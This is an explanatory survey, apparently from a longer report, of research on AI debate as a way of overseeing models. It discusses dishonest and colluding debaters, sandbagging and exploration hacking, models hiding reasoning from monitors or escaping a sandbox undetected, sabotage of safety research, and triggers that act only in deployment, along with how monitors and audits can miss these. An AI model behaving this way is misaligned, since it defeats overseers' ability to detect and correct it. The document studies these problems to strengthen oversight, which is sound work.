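- **Number of critiques.** In Google DeepMind's main experiments, each solution got one critique, which can easily miss a flaw that Arcadia Alignment's average over 50 critiques would reflect.
- **Instructions.** Arcadia Alignment's critic could never concede. If Google DeepMind's frozen critics had the default instruction to confirm solutions that seemed correct, they may have endorsed wrong answers. A trained critic learned to ignore that instruction.
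- **Strength of selection.** Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one, which had not clearly happened in its experiments.

The two results are compatible if a frozen critic helps at first but stops helping as the proposer adapts. An experiment could test this by comparing accuracy over the course of training with no critic, a frozen critic and a trained critic, using the same judge and the same number of critiques.

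If a frozen critic does fail in this way, a researcher with only text access could switch between critics from several developers, so that the proposer can't adapt to one set of blind spots. The program could also collect wrong solutions that got past the critic and add them to the critic's prompt after every few training steps. Finding those solutions would require some other method, such as occasional checks by an expert. None of these studies tested either approach.

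### When incentives don't lead to learning

Prover-estimator debate has stronger theoretical guarantees than an ordinary critique, but those guarantees hold only if training finds the right strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both players and found that neither learned much.

The prover and the estimator were separate copies of a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters, and the questions were about long stories. The prover supplied the sub-claims, and the estimator assigned them probabilities. In place of a human, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the final claim through an API, by majority vote over several replies. The program updated the estimator after every round to lower its Brier score, and updated the prover after every fifth round.

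The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, so its behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

Several problems reinforced one another. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the original claim, so a ruling on a sub-claim was weak evidence of whether the original claim was true. The resulting labels were too noisy for the estimator to learn good probabilities. In one example, the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level even though it had been given the story. The prover was supposed to earn rewards by finding the estimator's mistakes, but these rewards were too noisy for it to learn which choices worked.

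The experiment can't establish Guan and Hou's claim that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale, because it used small models that struggle to break down a claim or estimate a probability, and the protocol depends on both skills. The debates were also shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the experiment didn't test the problem the protocol was designed to solve. Guan and Hou sensibly propose to first check that the final rulings are reliable, then train the estimator by itself, and only then train the two players together.

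Theoretical work also suggests that good incentives may not be enough. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier proofs mostly assume the debaters already know what will convince the judge. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from a series of questions, seeing a verdict on each debate but never the right answer.

For some problems of this kind, cooperating debaters can learn the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes, but opposed debaters can't learn them at all. An opponent rewarded only for winning has no incentive to produce the debates that would teach the proposer most about the judge. Cooperation would be hard to arrange in practice, because the cooperating debaters in the theory share the goal of finding the truth, and training can't reward that directly if nobody knows the answer. Rewarding both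 debaters for a favourable verdict would bring back the risk of collusion that the zero-sum rule was meant to prevent.

Lechner and colleagues also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes. They construct problems that a learner can master after *d* mistakes if every verdict is right. If *k* verdicts are wrong, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each question, a learner can keep its mistakes to slightly more than *k* in the long run when *k* labels are wrong. These are worst cases, and Google DeepMind's proposer improved even though its judge was often wrong.

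## Tests of debate combined with other oversight methods

A judge's mistakes limit what debate can do, whether the verdict settles one question or trains a model. Other oversight methods might make up for some of those mistakes. Kenton and colleagues used debate as the reward in AI feedback, and researchers have also tested it with checking tools, weak-to-strong training and distillation. Others have proposed letting debaters inspect each other's internals, or having a separate monitor read the debaters' private reasoning, but nobody seems to have tested either combination.

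### Checking tools

A checking tool gives the judge facts that can be accepted without trusting either debater. The program that runs the debate already checks quotations, and it could also run code or look up figures and add the results to the transcript. These checks happen outside the models, so text-only access is enough.

Code is an obvious place to start because a computer can check some of the critics' objections. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics gave judges concrete objections, such as an input on which the proposer's program fails. Running the program on that input would test the objection, which would be useful because model critics sometimes invent problems.

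However, the tool has to check the point in dispute. In Arcadia Alignment's random-walk example, the winning critique miscalculated the answer as 4. Running the proposer's program would only have confirmed that it returned 6. Simulating the walk would have shown that the answer was 5, so both the program and the critique were wrong.

In a small 2026 experiment, a judge with a few chances to check facts did worse than a judge with none. The questions were about three fictional continents and required combining several facts from a page-long description. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could both see the description, debated each of 106 questions three times. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, couldn't see it. To check a fact, the judge asked another copy of the 70B model whether the description supported a claim, and the reply was "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

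| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest debater's wins, 70B judge | Dishonest debater's wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates only) | 0.0% | not tested |

The experimenter read the debates that a judge decided correctly without asking the checker questions but incorrectly when it asked them. About 60% of the larger judge's new errors began with a misleading reply from the checker. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed, so the checker should have replied "not addressed". It replied "no", which undermined an honest debater.

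In about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors, the judge picked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater to check, the checker correctly confirmed it, and the judge then believed the rest of that debater's argument.

Both errors come from giving a check too much weight. Suppose the judge is deciding between debaters A and B. The result of a check should change the odds like this:

new odds on A = old odds on A × P(result | A is right) / P(result | B is right)

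If the debater for "yes" in the supply-contract debate mentions that the contract runs for three years, a search will confirm it. But the contract would run for three years whether or not the supplier can raise its prices in the first year. The fact is equally probable under either answer, so confirming it should not make "yes" more or less likely.

The larger judge had little to gain from the tool. It made six errors in 318 debates without the tool, and 30 when it could ask two questions. The smaller judge had more room to improve, but its errors rose from 59 to 83. The larger judge's perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that more checking solves the problem, because it covers only 39 debates. At the 5.3% error rate it had with five questions, the judge would get all 39 right about 12% of the time.

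The real mistake may have been letting the judge choose what to check. In the theoretical protocols, Bob chooses which of Alice's claims to examine, because he gains by exposing a false one. In a debate with tools, each debater could likewise choose one of its opponent's claims for the program to check, though this version is untested. The program would also have to distinguish claims that the source contradicts from claims that the source doesn't mention.

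### Weak-to-strong training

Tools supplement the judge's knowledge during a debate. Weak-to-strong training accepts that the supervisor is weak and relies on a strong model to learn more from the supervisor's labels than the supervisor knows. Researchers first train a small model on true answers. The small model then labels new questions, and a larger model learns from those labels. They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

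PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on true answers − weak model)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means training on the weak labels worked as well as training on the true answers.

Debate can improve a weak model's labels. In a design from *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two models argue for and against each proposed answer, and the weak model reads their final explanations before it labels the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Lang, Huang and Li also trained the weak model on debates to teach it how to use them.

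The weak model was Qwen-7B and the strong one was Qwen-14B. For each question, two copies of Qwen-14B debated for three turns whether an answer was correct. Four copies of the weak model each trained on a different set of these debates, with the true answers as labels. Their average predictions on new questions then became the labels for the strong model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Weak model | Strong model, ordinary weak labels | Strong model, labels from debate | Strong model, true answers | PGR without and with debate |
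|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 44.1% → 76.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 51.3% → 69.2% |
| Reading with common sense (CosmosQA) | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 30.4% → 56.5% |
| Human preferences (AnthropicHH) | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 35.0% → 70.0% |

Debate added only 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. The rise in PGR looks large because the gap between the weak model and the best strong model was only 2.0 to 3.9 points. The preference result means almost nothing, because half the answers in that set were correct, so guessing scores 50%, and even the model trained on true answers reached only 50.8%. The tables also have no error bars.

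Most of the gain came from using four different debates. With a single weak model that had read one debate per question, the strong model improved by 0.2 points on three tasks and not at all on the fourth. Averaging four weak models that had read the same debates helped little more. Lang and colleagues concluded that the gain depended on variety among the arguments. Labels based on consultancy led to lower accuracy on all four tasks. They don't state whether that version also averaged four models with different transcripts, so it is hard to tell whether the weak models needed opposing arguments or just several independent explanations.

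The debaters only have to produce text, so they could be closed models. Both learners need training, and Lang and colleagues also attached a new output layer to each, which requires access to their weights. Training the weak model also requires true answers. In real oversight, those would come from questions people can already answer, and the weak model might learn signs of honesty from these questions that don't hold on harder ones.

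The two methods can also work against each other. A strong model can often ignore a weak teacher's scattered mistakes because they form no pattern. But persuasive falsehoods may fool the teacher in the same way on many similar questions, and the strong model could learn that pattern too.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a weak model to criticise a strong model's work rather than to provide labels. The strong model then learns to do by itself what it did with the help of the criticism. The strong model's performance improved over successive rounds of training on reasoning and alignment tasks. The method has no judge or opponent, so the result supports weak supervision through criticism more than it supports debate.

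### Training a judge on transcripts

Distillation here means training one model on text that other models wrote. Anyone who can buy debates from a closed model can train an open-weight judge on the transcripts, without access to the debaters' weights. The aim is to make the judge better at evaluating later debates.

Such a judge may also learn things that nobody meant to teach it. In *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a dishonest debater who always defends the right answer. In one of their stories, a woman called Ann finds a parcel on her doorstep on a Tuesday. The debate is about what she never received from the company, and the right answer is a reply to her complaint. The dishonest debater argues for that answer but also says that the mailman brought a letter on Wednesday. The verdict is right and no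 checker would object, but in this example the judge trained on the debate later answers that the parcel came on Wednesday.

Wang and colleagues built 222 pairs of questions about stories and 101 pairs about science. Each pair had a monitored question, which the debate was about, and a hidden question on related material. They trained three judges with 8 to 20 billion parameters on honest or dishonest debates, then had them answer both questions without the story or the transcript.

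Ordinary testing showed no sign of harm on the story questions. For gpt-oss-20b, training on dishonest debates raised accuracy from 53.6% to 80.6% on the monitored questions and from 63.1% to 64.0% on the hidden ones. The gain on the monitored questions partly reflects memorization, because most of the test questions were also in the training set. Ordinary testing did reveal harm on the science questions, where training on dishonest debates lowered accuracy on the hidden questions from 62.4% to 49.5% for gpt-oss-20b and from 52.5% to 44.4% for the Llama judge, though it raised accuracy from 58.4% to 63.4% for the Qwen judge.

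The audit looks for individual answers that got worse, even where the average improved. It compares the judge's probability of giving the right answer before and after training, and divides the loss on the hidden question by the gain on the monitored one:

degradation = (hidden before − hidden after) / (monitored after − monitored before)

If the probability falls from 0.70 to 0.55 for the hidden question and rises from 0.50 to 0.80 for the monitored question, the degradation is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. If the monitored question shows almost no gain, a small positive constant replaces the denominator. Another model rewords the hidden question in up to 100 ways, and the audit reports a failure as soon as the degradation for one wording exceeds a chosen threshold.

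When no wording fails, the auditor draws fresh wordings at random to estimate a lower bound on the share that are safe. If that share is π, the chance that *t* random wordings all pass is πᵗ. If all *t* pass, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that π is at least 0.05^(1/*t*). This bound is about 97% after 100 passes and reaches 99% after 299. The auditor can check the bound after every wording and stop at any point without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee covers only wordings like those the chosen models produce.

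With gpt-oss-20b, the search found a failure for 103 of the 222 hidden story questions after training on dishonest debates, and for 90 after training on honest ones. On the science questions, the counts were 40 and 35 out of 101. The difference went the same way for all three judges, but neither gap would be statistically significant by itself. Even honest debates made the judge less reliable on some wording of 90 hidden story questions, or about two in five.

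The attack was also stronger than anything a text-only debater could manage. Wang and colleagues used the judge's gradients to choose a string of 16 tokens, which they added to the dishonest debater's final argument. A closed model would have to rely on wording alone, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

Wang and colleagues call their audit black-box, but it uses token probabilities. An auditor with access only to text could ask both versions of the judge each wording 100 times. For 100 wordings of one hidden question, that would take 20,000 requests. The estimated change in probability would have a standard error of up to √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.07. At that error, chance alone would produce a largest apparent drop of about 0.18 among the 100 wordings, so the auditor would have to test any suspicious wording again.

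Auditors also need access to the judge as it was before training, which is easy for the company that trained it but not for its customers. Above all, they have to think of the hidden question and know its answer. A judge that learned about prices from contract debates might also have picked up a false belief about termination, which the audit would find only if someone asked about it.

### Debaters that inspect each other

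In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of debate in which the debaters get interpretability tools, which help people understand the computations inside a network. The judge then might not have to rely on the debaters' arguments alone. One debater, Alice, can examine the internals of the other, Bob, and win by showing the judge evidence that Bob is being deceptive or planning something dangerous. If the debate includes cross-examination, she can also examine a copy of Bob from any earlier point in the debate.

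The 2018 proposal had already suggested that debaters might see each other's activations. Hubinger's version adds a reward for finding dangerous thinking, so the debaters learn to oversee each other as well as to argue. In principle, a model as capable as its opponent is better placed than a person to understand the opponent's internal computation.

Text-only access rules this out because the activations never leave the provider's computers. Alice could ask Bob to describe his own internals, but his reply would be just another argument. A provider could run the tools itself and add the results to the transcript. This would give outsiders useful evidence without handing over the model, but they would have to trust the provider's tools and its account of the results.

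Hubinger pointed out two difficulties that apply even with full access to the models. The second debater has to defend the second-best answer, and so argues for something it doesn't believe. A tool that detects deception would find it in every such debate, whether or not the model is dangerous. Also, a debater learns to catch deceptive opponents only if it faces some in training, but the method is supposed to avoid producing deceptive models.

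The first difficulty is smaller in the proposer-critic format, where a critic can agree with a correct answer, but the judge would still have to assess the evidence. If Alice claims that a pattern of activity in Bob means he is lying, Bob will offer an innocent explanation, and a lawyer judging a contract debate can't tell who is right. Training also creates a risk, because a debater that loses whenever it is detected by the tools has an incentive to think in ways they don't detect.

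No published experiment seems to have tested debaters that use such tools on each other. The idea is as old as most of debate theory but has much less supporting evidence than ordinary debate.

### Monitoring the debaters' reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text is easier to read than activations. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that developers could monitor it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that this opportunity might be fragile.

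Debate usually hides the debaters' scratchpad reasoning from the judge. A debater assigned the wrong answer might write "the contract clearly forbids this, so I should change the subject", and a judge who read that would decide the debate without testing the argument. If the judge saw the scratchpad during training, debaters would also learn to use it to persuade. But if nobody reads it, a debater can plan a deception there unnoticed.

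A separate monitor could resolve this. The program would send the reasoning to a model that plays no part in the debate. If that model raised a warning, the program would send the case to a person and leave both debaters' rewards unchanged. If warnings reduced the reward, training would favour debaters that plan deceptions without writing them down.

Which behavior is suspicious depends on the debate format. When the program assigns the answers, one debater is usually following instructions to argue for a false one, so a monitor for deception would flag nearly every debate. With a proposer and a critic, the monitor could compare the critic's private conclusion with its public one. This might show whether a critic that has learned never to concede, like the one Kenton and colleagues trained, attacks solutions it has privately concluded are correct.

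This arrangement needs only text, provided the model's maker returns the full reasoning. Without it, the monitor has nothing to read.

The written reasoning has become less dependable in recent models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report on the same tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

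Part of the problem is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Planning a misleading 150-word argument may well be easier than solving the 40-minute problems.

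Models can also control what they write. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes OpenAI's tests of whether models can alter their reasoning when instructed to. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded about 61% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol about 16%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking less than 2%. In some tests, Astra also wrote much less once it knew someone was monitoring it.

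Debate is particularly vulnerable to models hiding their reasoning because its turns are short. AISI found that models still struggle to leave out specified content when their reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words, but a debater may need only a few hundred words to prepare a short argument. AISI mostly tested what models can do when instructed to, and gave no figures for how often they hide reasoning in normal use.

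Monitoring actions, the obvious fallback, has also become less reliable. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest simulated sandbox (a restricted environment), 45% of its attempted escapes succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, up from less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes happened in about 16% of all runs. An action monitor would add little to a debate anyway, because a debater's only actions are its arguments, which the judge already reads.

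凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In debate, a monitor's warning would therefore be worth investigating, but the absence of a warning would be weak evidence that a debater is honest.

### Access and evidence

| Method combined with debate | Access needed | Status | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking tools | Text only | Tested | Weak. In one small experiment, a few checks made judges worse. Letting the opponent choose the check is untested. |
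| Weak-to-strong training | Text from the debaters, weights of both learners | Tested | Weak. Accuracy rose by about one point or less with one pair of older models. |
| Distillation into a judge | Text from the debaters, fine-tuning of the judge | Tested | Moderate that training can harm related answers, weak that dishonest debaters make this worse. |
| Audit of a distilled judge | Token probabilities from the judge before and after training | Tested | Moderate. On the story questions, it found failures that average accuracy concealed. A text-only version is untested. |
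| Interpretability | Internal activations of the debaters | Proposed | None for the combination. |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Text only, if the provider returns the full reasoning | Proposed | None for the combination. Tests of monitoring alone show that it is getting less reliable. |

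## A safety case based on debate and what text cannot show

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that the risks of using a system for a given purpose, under given conditions, are acceptably low. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) wrote one for debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they don't think anyone could turn it into a strong argument with current techniques.

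The sketch concerns an AI research agent, slightly more capable than people, that works inside an AI company. The agent runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does one or two weeks' worth of human research and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results or hiding a bug in the code. To prevent this, the company trains it through debate. The safety case rests on four claims:

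1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake also counts as an error.

Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for AI start too late. Engineers make aircraft engines safe through decisions throughout the design, while AI developers tend to argue from tests of a finished model. The debate sketch partly avoids this objection because its main evidence concerns how the company trains the agent. But the sketch begins with a pretrained model and includes little about how the company produced that model.

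### Exploration guarantees and online training

Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that a model tries. If the critic knows how to expose a certain kind of faked result but never does so in training, training can't reinforce that objection, and the run may look finished although the critic could do much better. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters aren't missing large rewards by leaving some arguments untried, but nobody yet knows how to get a reliable one.

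Online training means continuing to train the agent while it is in use. This is necessary because real research questions will differ from the ones in training, and an agent that learned to be honest on the training questions may not be honest on the new ones. Under the sketch, debates cover every answer and action, and the company retrains the agent after every *k* decisions. If a single decision can do at most ρ damage, the agent can do at most ρ*k* before the next update. For example, if a bad answer wastes at most one day of work and the company retrains after every 20 answers, it can lose at most 20 days between updates.

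With a perfect training signal, the total loss over *T* decisions would grow in proportion to ρ*k*√*T*, so the average loss per decision would shrink. Debate leaves some error rate ε′, which adds a loss proportional to ρε′*T*. Quadrupling the number of decisions doubles the first loss and quadruples the second, so in the long run most of the loss comes from errors that debate misses.

### Has the agent learned to play well?

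Training has succeeded in this sense when it reaches an equilibrium, where neither debater could raise its expected reward by changing its policy. A steady win rate doesn't prove this, because both debaters may be improving at the same pace, so Kenton and colleagues played saved versions of their model against slightly earlier and later ones. Both debaters eventually stopped improving, with no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies that beat one another.

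An outsider could repeat this test using only text if the developer made the saved versions available. Even then, the test would show only that neither side was still improving against similar opponents, so a critic that had never tried its best argument would also pass.

Best-of-N sampling can check the finished model using only its text outputs. If the strongest of 50 sampled critiques defeats the proposer much more often than an ordinary critique does, the model can produce winning arguments that training has not taught it to use reliably. If the strongest critique does little better, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that is hiding an argument could leave it out of all 50.

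Someone with the weights could freeze the proposer and train the critic further. Buhl and colleagues suggest that if the proposer's reward hardly falls, the proposer was probably already playing well. This test has the same weakness, since the critic might hold back in the extra training too.

Nobody can yet show that a training run has found the best available strategies rather than a stable set of mediocre ones. In its research agenda, UK AISI expects that showing this will probably require some understanding of the model's internals.

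### Does playing well mean giving correct answers?

Buhl and colleagues can't compare the agent's answers with the truth, because debate is meant for questions whose answers people can't check. They instead imagine an exhaustive debate that follows every argument and counterargument, with a judge at the end of every branch, though it couldn't be run in practice. They then claim that a real debate gives nearly the same answers as the exhaustive one, and that the exhaustive one is nearly always right.

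The first part has to be proved, which requires no access to any model. Prover-estimator debate and the newer protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* now have such proofs for arguments that don't depend on a few fragile steps. It is unclear how many research questions have arguments like that. An evaluator could investigate this with text alone by slightly changing the probabilities of the sub-claims and checking whether the conclusion changes.

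The second part could fail even if the debaters are perfect. Some of what experts know can't be argued step by step. A false conclusion might also survive if a debater uses the same word in different senses in different branches, since each judge sees only one branch.

The judge is another difficulty, because debate training needs so many rulings that the sketch has a model predict what a person would decide. This works only if people don't make large systematic errors and the model predicts their decisions accurately. An evaluator can test both with text by giving people and the model the same questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues found that debates that made people more accurate had mixed effects on model judges, so the developer can't assume that the model will agree with people. These tests can't cover the most important questions, where nobody knows the answer. A capable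 judge model might also deliberately misrepresent human judgement to help the debaters.

### Does the error rate stay low?

Anyone who can query the agent can give it the same test every week and see whether its accuracy changes. But checking whether online training works as planned requires the developer's records, which would show how often the company retrains the agent, whether debates cover every action, and whether all running copies receive the updates.

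Google DeepMind's experiment provides no evidence for this claim, because its debates end when training ends, so they can't correct errors that appear later. Customers of a commercial model are in a similar position, because they can stop using a model that gets worse but usually can't retrain it.

Online training also corrects an error only after the agent has made it, so it does not help when a single error could be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues say their argument fails in such high-stakes settings, which probably include the most dangerous future systems. They suggest debating several candidate actions before the agent takes one, but are far from confident that this would be enough.

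### Can the setting tolerate the errors?

This claim depends on how many bad actions are needed for sabotage to succeed. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires ten. The average run then contains two bad actions. If they occurred at random, only about one run in 20,000 would contain ten or more. But an agent that chose when to misbehave could take ten bad actions in every fifth run and none in the other four, and the average would still be two. UK AISI recognises that errors under a model's strategic control are the worst case for safety.

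Resetting the data centre between runs is supposed to prevent such planning by erasing the agent's memory. But the agent wouldn't need a memory if it followed a simple rule, such as sabotaging only papers about monitoring. Buhl and colleagues accept that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

The company also runs several debates about each finished paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. Red teams can test such checks with text alone, by writing sabotaged papers and counting how many pass. The early evidence is discouraging. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), the red team could interfere at any stage from experimental design to the presentation of results, and auditors struggled to catch the sabotage even with full transcripts.

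The number of actions per run, the security of the data centre and the thoroughness of the resets are facts about the company, so questioning the model can't establish them. Nobody can say with confidence how few bad actions would be enough, partly because a paper can mislead with statements that are all true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows more generally that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else a debate conveys.

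### Debaters that cooperate

Two debaters might collude. The critic could overlook a faked result if it predicts that its opponent will do the same when they swap roles. Copies of one model could do this most easily because they can predict each other's behaviour. The transcript would look like an ordinary debate in which the critic found only minor faults.

Kenton and colleagues accept that debate gives accurate verdicts only if both sides try their hardest to win, and that models that are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude. They reply that training can begin with models that aren't yet misaligned enough to collude. Each update then favours the debater that beats its opponent, which should stop collusion from developing. They therefore recommend training models through debate before relying on debates to catch bad behaviour after deployment.

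This reply assumes that the developer starts with a suitable model. Before debate training, the model goes through pretraining and often other training, and no existing test can rule out that it has already learned to collude. The reply also assumes that a critic sometimes stops colluding and that the judge rewards it for this. If the critic never does, training has nothing to reinforce, so the argument against collusion also needs an exploration guarantee.

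People with text-only access receive a model after all its training and can't choose where that training starts. They can use debaters from different developers, which should make it harder for the debaters to coordinate. They can also show a critic the same flawed work in two separate requests, attributing it once to a copy of the critic and once to another company's model. If the critic finds fewer flaws when the work is attributed to its copy, it shouldn't be trusted to examine that copy's work. Even if it treats both the same, it may have recognised the test.

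### Debaters that hold back

A critic that deliberately writes weak objections looks much like one that can't write better ones. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators can tell such models apart. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. Another team spent up to 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' activations. It classified one model correctly, missed one of the two that were underperforming, and wrongly flagged the three that weren't. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

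Training was still the most useful tool. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every model that had been deliberately underperforming. It also improved some models that had not been, so it was better at removing deliberate underperformance than at proving it.

Text-only detection worked better for Jang, Falck and colleagues in *Exploration Hacking* (2026). They taught a model to write subtly faulty code whenever a task seemed to come from a safety evaluation. Its code passed about 65% of the tests on ordinary tasks and 20% on apparent safety evaluations, and reinforcement learning did not close the gap. But another model could reliably distinguish the taught model from weaker, honest ones by reading only its code and brief explanations. Adding random noise to the taught model's weights also exposed it.

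The work of Taylor and colleagues suggests why the results differ. They found that models were harder to catch when they had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers than when they had learned from a model told to underperform. Jang and colleagues trained their coding model the second way and leave stealthier versions to future work. Neither study involved debaters, so it is unclear how well either kind of detection would work on a critic.

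### Debaters that behave differently when it matters

A debater might be honest in tests and dishonest in decisions that it recognises as real. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how hard this is to detect. If the feature that triggers the dishonesty appears in a fraction *p* of test questions, the chance that *m* random tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ᵐ. To encounter it with probability 1 − η, an evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/*p* tests. If the trigger appears in one test question in 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of encountering it, even though the same trigger could be present in most real decisions.

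This worst-case result doesn't show that real models have such triggers. An evaluator who guesses the trigger can test it directly. But if the trigger could be anything, choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help much.

Srivastava also shows that if a probe can detect the trigger inside the network, the number of samples needed no longer depends on how rare the trigger is in tests. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the evaluator with white-box access may also see cases from real use, while the one with black-box access may not.

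Anyone who uses a model can get part of that advantage without access to its weights by reviewing a random sample of its real decisions. If the trigger is present in half of them, a random sample of five has a 97% chance of including at least one case with the trigger. The reviewer still has to recognise the bad behaviour, which may be hard for the same reasons that made debate necessary. Online training also draws its cases from real use, so it closes the same gap between testing and deployment.

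### What outside evaluators can see

In January 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. There are too many possible inputs to test, and developers who know the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Outsiders also can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. In a debate, a filter that blocks an argument could make a capable critic look weak. Casper and his colleagues wanted auditors to be able to examine and fine-tune models, and to see documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

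*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published that October, gives a more favourable view of black-box access. Black-box tests draw evidence directly from the system's behaviour and can be reused after the developer changes how it trains the model. Cen and Alur, who wrote the paper, regard black-box access as the minimum for an audit. They agree that it isn't always enough, but think access to the whole training process is often unnecessary. The sandbagging experiment gives some support to both sides, since permission to train the models helped but the activation probes raised false alarms.

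According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders at the start of 2026 still often had only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and deeper access was rare. Charnock and colleagues add that even in black-box testing, safeguards meant for the public can hide what a model can do, and request limits can leave evaluators with too little data for a statistically significant result.

Some evaluators can test models before release. Under an arrangement with Anthropic, UK AISI tested early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for a tendency to sabotage safety research. In one test, the evaluators checked whether the models would sabotage research without being prompted to. In another, they gave the models a record of work in which sabotage had already begun and checked whether the models continued it.

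Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement in which outsiders can run any procedure on a model through a controlled interface but can't copy its weights. Evaluators of a safety case based on debate could use such an interface to play saved versions of the model against one another and train a new critic against the finished proposer. They would still need the company's records to check how online training works in practice.
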